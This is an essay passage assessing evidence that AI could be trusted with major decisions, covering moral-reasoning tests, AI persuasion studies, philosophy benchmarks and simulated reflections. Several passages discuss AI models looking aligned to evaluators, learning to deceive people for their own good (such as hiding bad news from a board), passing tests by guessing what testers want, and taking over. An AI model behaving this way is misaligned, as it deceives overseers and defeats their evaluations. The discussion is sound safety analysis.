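Kilov and colleagues also included professional philosophers in the second experiment, and the assessors did not rate them above members of the public. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or they may have one that ordinary assessors can't see. If the second explanation is right, ordinary assessors wouldn't notice excellent moral judgement in an AI either.

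In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) retested models on MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier tests had marked models' free-form answers against these lists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays. When asked to write checklists too, three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, compared with about 70% in their essays.

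But four much smaller models covered 81–86%, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their essays, the small models scored only 54–58%. So the checklist test barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. It shows that models know which considerations are relevant, but provides much less evidence about whether they can weigh them. Another AI model also did the marking.

A model that lists all the right considerations may not act on any of them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. One test is to change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the model's judgements change. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear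 cases. A model whose judgements depend that much on incidental emotional context would be a poor choice to govern anything.

None of these experiments measured the quality of long-run decisions. The longest time horizon in any of them was 30 years, in the trustees' estimate, which the models made up themselves.

### Why human approval is weak evidence

Several of these experiments measure quality by people's preferences. That works only if people tend to prefer answers because the answers are good. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people reward answers that agree with them more reliably than answers that correct them. They add that raters judge by fluency, confidence and length when a subject is beyond their expertise.

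Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the policies, prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters included four world champions. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

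In the last experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of human debaters. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

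If AIs argued for a handoff and most people then approved it, the vote would be poor evidence that the handoff was wise, because an AI could win the same vote with a bad plan. The vote might still matter for legitimacy, but a defender of Estlund's view would presumably want voters to be able to tell when someone is misleading them.

The experiments also suggest some safeguards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People could therefore wait months after last talking to the AI before recording their approval, and require it to write at human length and speed in the conversations before that. These safeguards are hard to keep up if everyone talks to AI every day, and they don't prevent the mistakes people make on their own.

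### The tests proposed for handoff

Bentham's Bulldog lists philosophical aptitude as one of six preconditions and suggests testing it by surveying professional philosophers and by building philosophy benchmarks. He also wants AIs to prove themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

**Surveying philosophers.** Philosophers are probably better than the public at spotting a bad argument, but they might still be persuaded by an AI that produces plausible claims faster than they can check them. They could also each approve of something different. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any of them. A totalist might be impressed by an AI because it improved her defence of totalism, and a critical-level theorist might be equally impressed by its case against totalism.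 A survey would count both as approving of the AI, though neither had learned how it would use a galaxy's resources.

A better survey would ask philosophers to judge arguments against their own views without telling them which came from AI, then ask again a few months later. If a philosopher still thought that an AI's argument had exposed a serious flaw in her life's work, that would be stronger evidence than if she had enjoyed talking with the AI. Even then, the survey would test whether AIs are good at philosophy, not whether they would act on their conclusions.

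**Philosophy benchmarks.** *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is close to what Bentham's Bulldog wants. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, with expert ratings for qualities such as strength, clarity and how central the target is. The experts rated arguments instead of conclusions, so the dataset doesn't require known answers to questions such as whether utilitarianism is true. People who disagree about utilitarianism can often still agree that an objection to it is strong or irrelevant.

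One position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second premise contains a hidden "ought", since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. One critique mistakenly places the "ought" in the first premise, which only describes what she believes. Three experts rated the strength of that critique between 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

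A benchmark like this can expose a poor philosopher but is much less able to identify one better than the people who made it. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the main ranking scores models by their agreement with her. An AI that noticed something she had missed would lose marks for it. Cooper and colleagues reduced this problem by discussing large disagreements between raters, and Cooper rechecked her ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest models. But as models improve, someone would have to keep judging which disagreements show that a model has noticed something the raters missed.

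Models might also score well by recognising a critique's style rather than judging its strength, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

Having an AI run a company at least produces results that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI. Kazeev and Phan recommend this kind of test, in which people choose the measure of success beforehand. The test also allows a fair comparison with human managers.

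However, ruling out a 5% rate of serious failure would take about 60 companies, and 60 copies of one AI working in the same economy aren't independent trials, because they might all make the same mistake in the same recession. Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system rewarded purely for results may learn to deceive people for their own good. An AI that kept a company alive by hiding bad news from its board would look like a success on the balance sheet. It may therefore be most useful to watch how the AI treats the people who can dismiss it, especially when honesty would cost it money.

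Good behaviour in trials is also weak evidence for the alignment precondition. Kazeev and Phan point out that training AIs on human preferences pushes them to look aligned to evaluators, whether or not they are aligned in deployment. They add that methods for reducing AI deception are still only partly effective.

Failures in trials are more informative than successes. An AI that breaks the rules in a test has shown that it can't be trusted with more power, but one that follows them may be trustworthy or may have worked out what the testers wanted to see.

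### Agreement among simulated reflections

Even an honest and capable process might be path-dependent, so that its conclusions depend on where it started or which arguments came first. If people could simulate a long reflection, they could check for this by running it many times with different starting points. Some runs might begin with totalists and others with critical-level theorists. People could also vary the order in which the same arguments are introduced.

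Disagreement between the runs would be valuable evidence. If the totalists always ended as totalists and the critical-level theorists never changed their minds, the reflection would mostly be preserving its starting point. That would count heavily against letting a single run settle the future. But it wouldn't always show a mistake, because if values come from people's own attitudes, different groups could reflect perfectly well and still reach different conclusions.

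Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, if 60 independent runs reach the same conclusion, people can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would reach a different one. But this bounds how often runs diverge, not how often they are wrong. Kilov and colleagues collected five answers from each model for every dilemma but used only the first because the five were so similar. The other four would not have been independent confirmation that the first was right.

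The trustee experiment shows that agreement between different starting points can be misleading. A hundred voters with different backgrounds and politics seemed to converge on 92% support for more immigration once the models considered their long-term interests. But the models favoured more immigration before anyone told them about the voters, so the convergence is weak evidence that a hundred people would reach the same answer by reflecting.

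Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a simulated reflection reaches the right answer. If it does, all the runs agree 80% of the time. If it doesn't, a shared bias still makes them all agree 40% of the time. Seeing them agree should raise people's confidence to

(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 67%.

Another thousand runs of the same model would add little evidence, because the same bias would affect them too. Runs of models that different groups built from different data would help more, as long as the models' errors differed.

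The simulated people could also judge each other's runs. They might agree to throw out one in which a misaligned AI had taken over, or one in which a charismatic leader had stopped anyone from objecting. This could remove obvious corruption, but someone has to choose the voting rule, and if most of the runs had gone wrong in the same way, the people in them could outvote those in the sound runs. The simulations also raise a moral problem, because one accurate enough to predict what people would conclude after a thousand years might contain people whose lives matter, and creating them for a test would itself be an irreversible decision.
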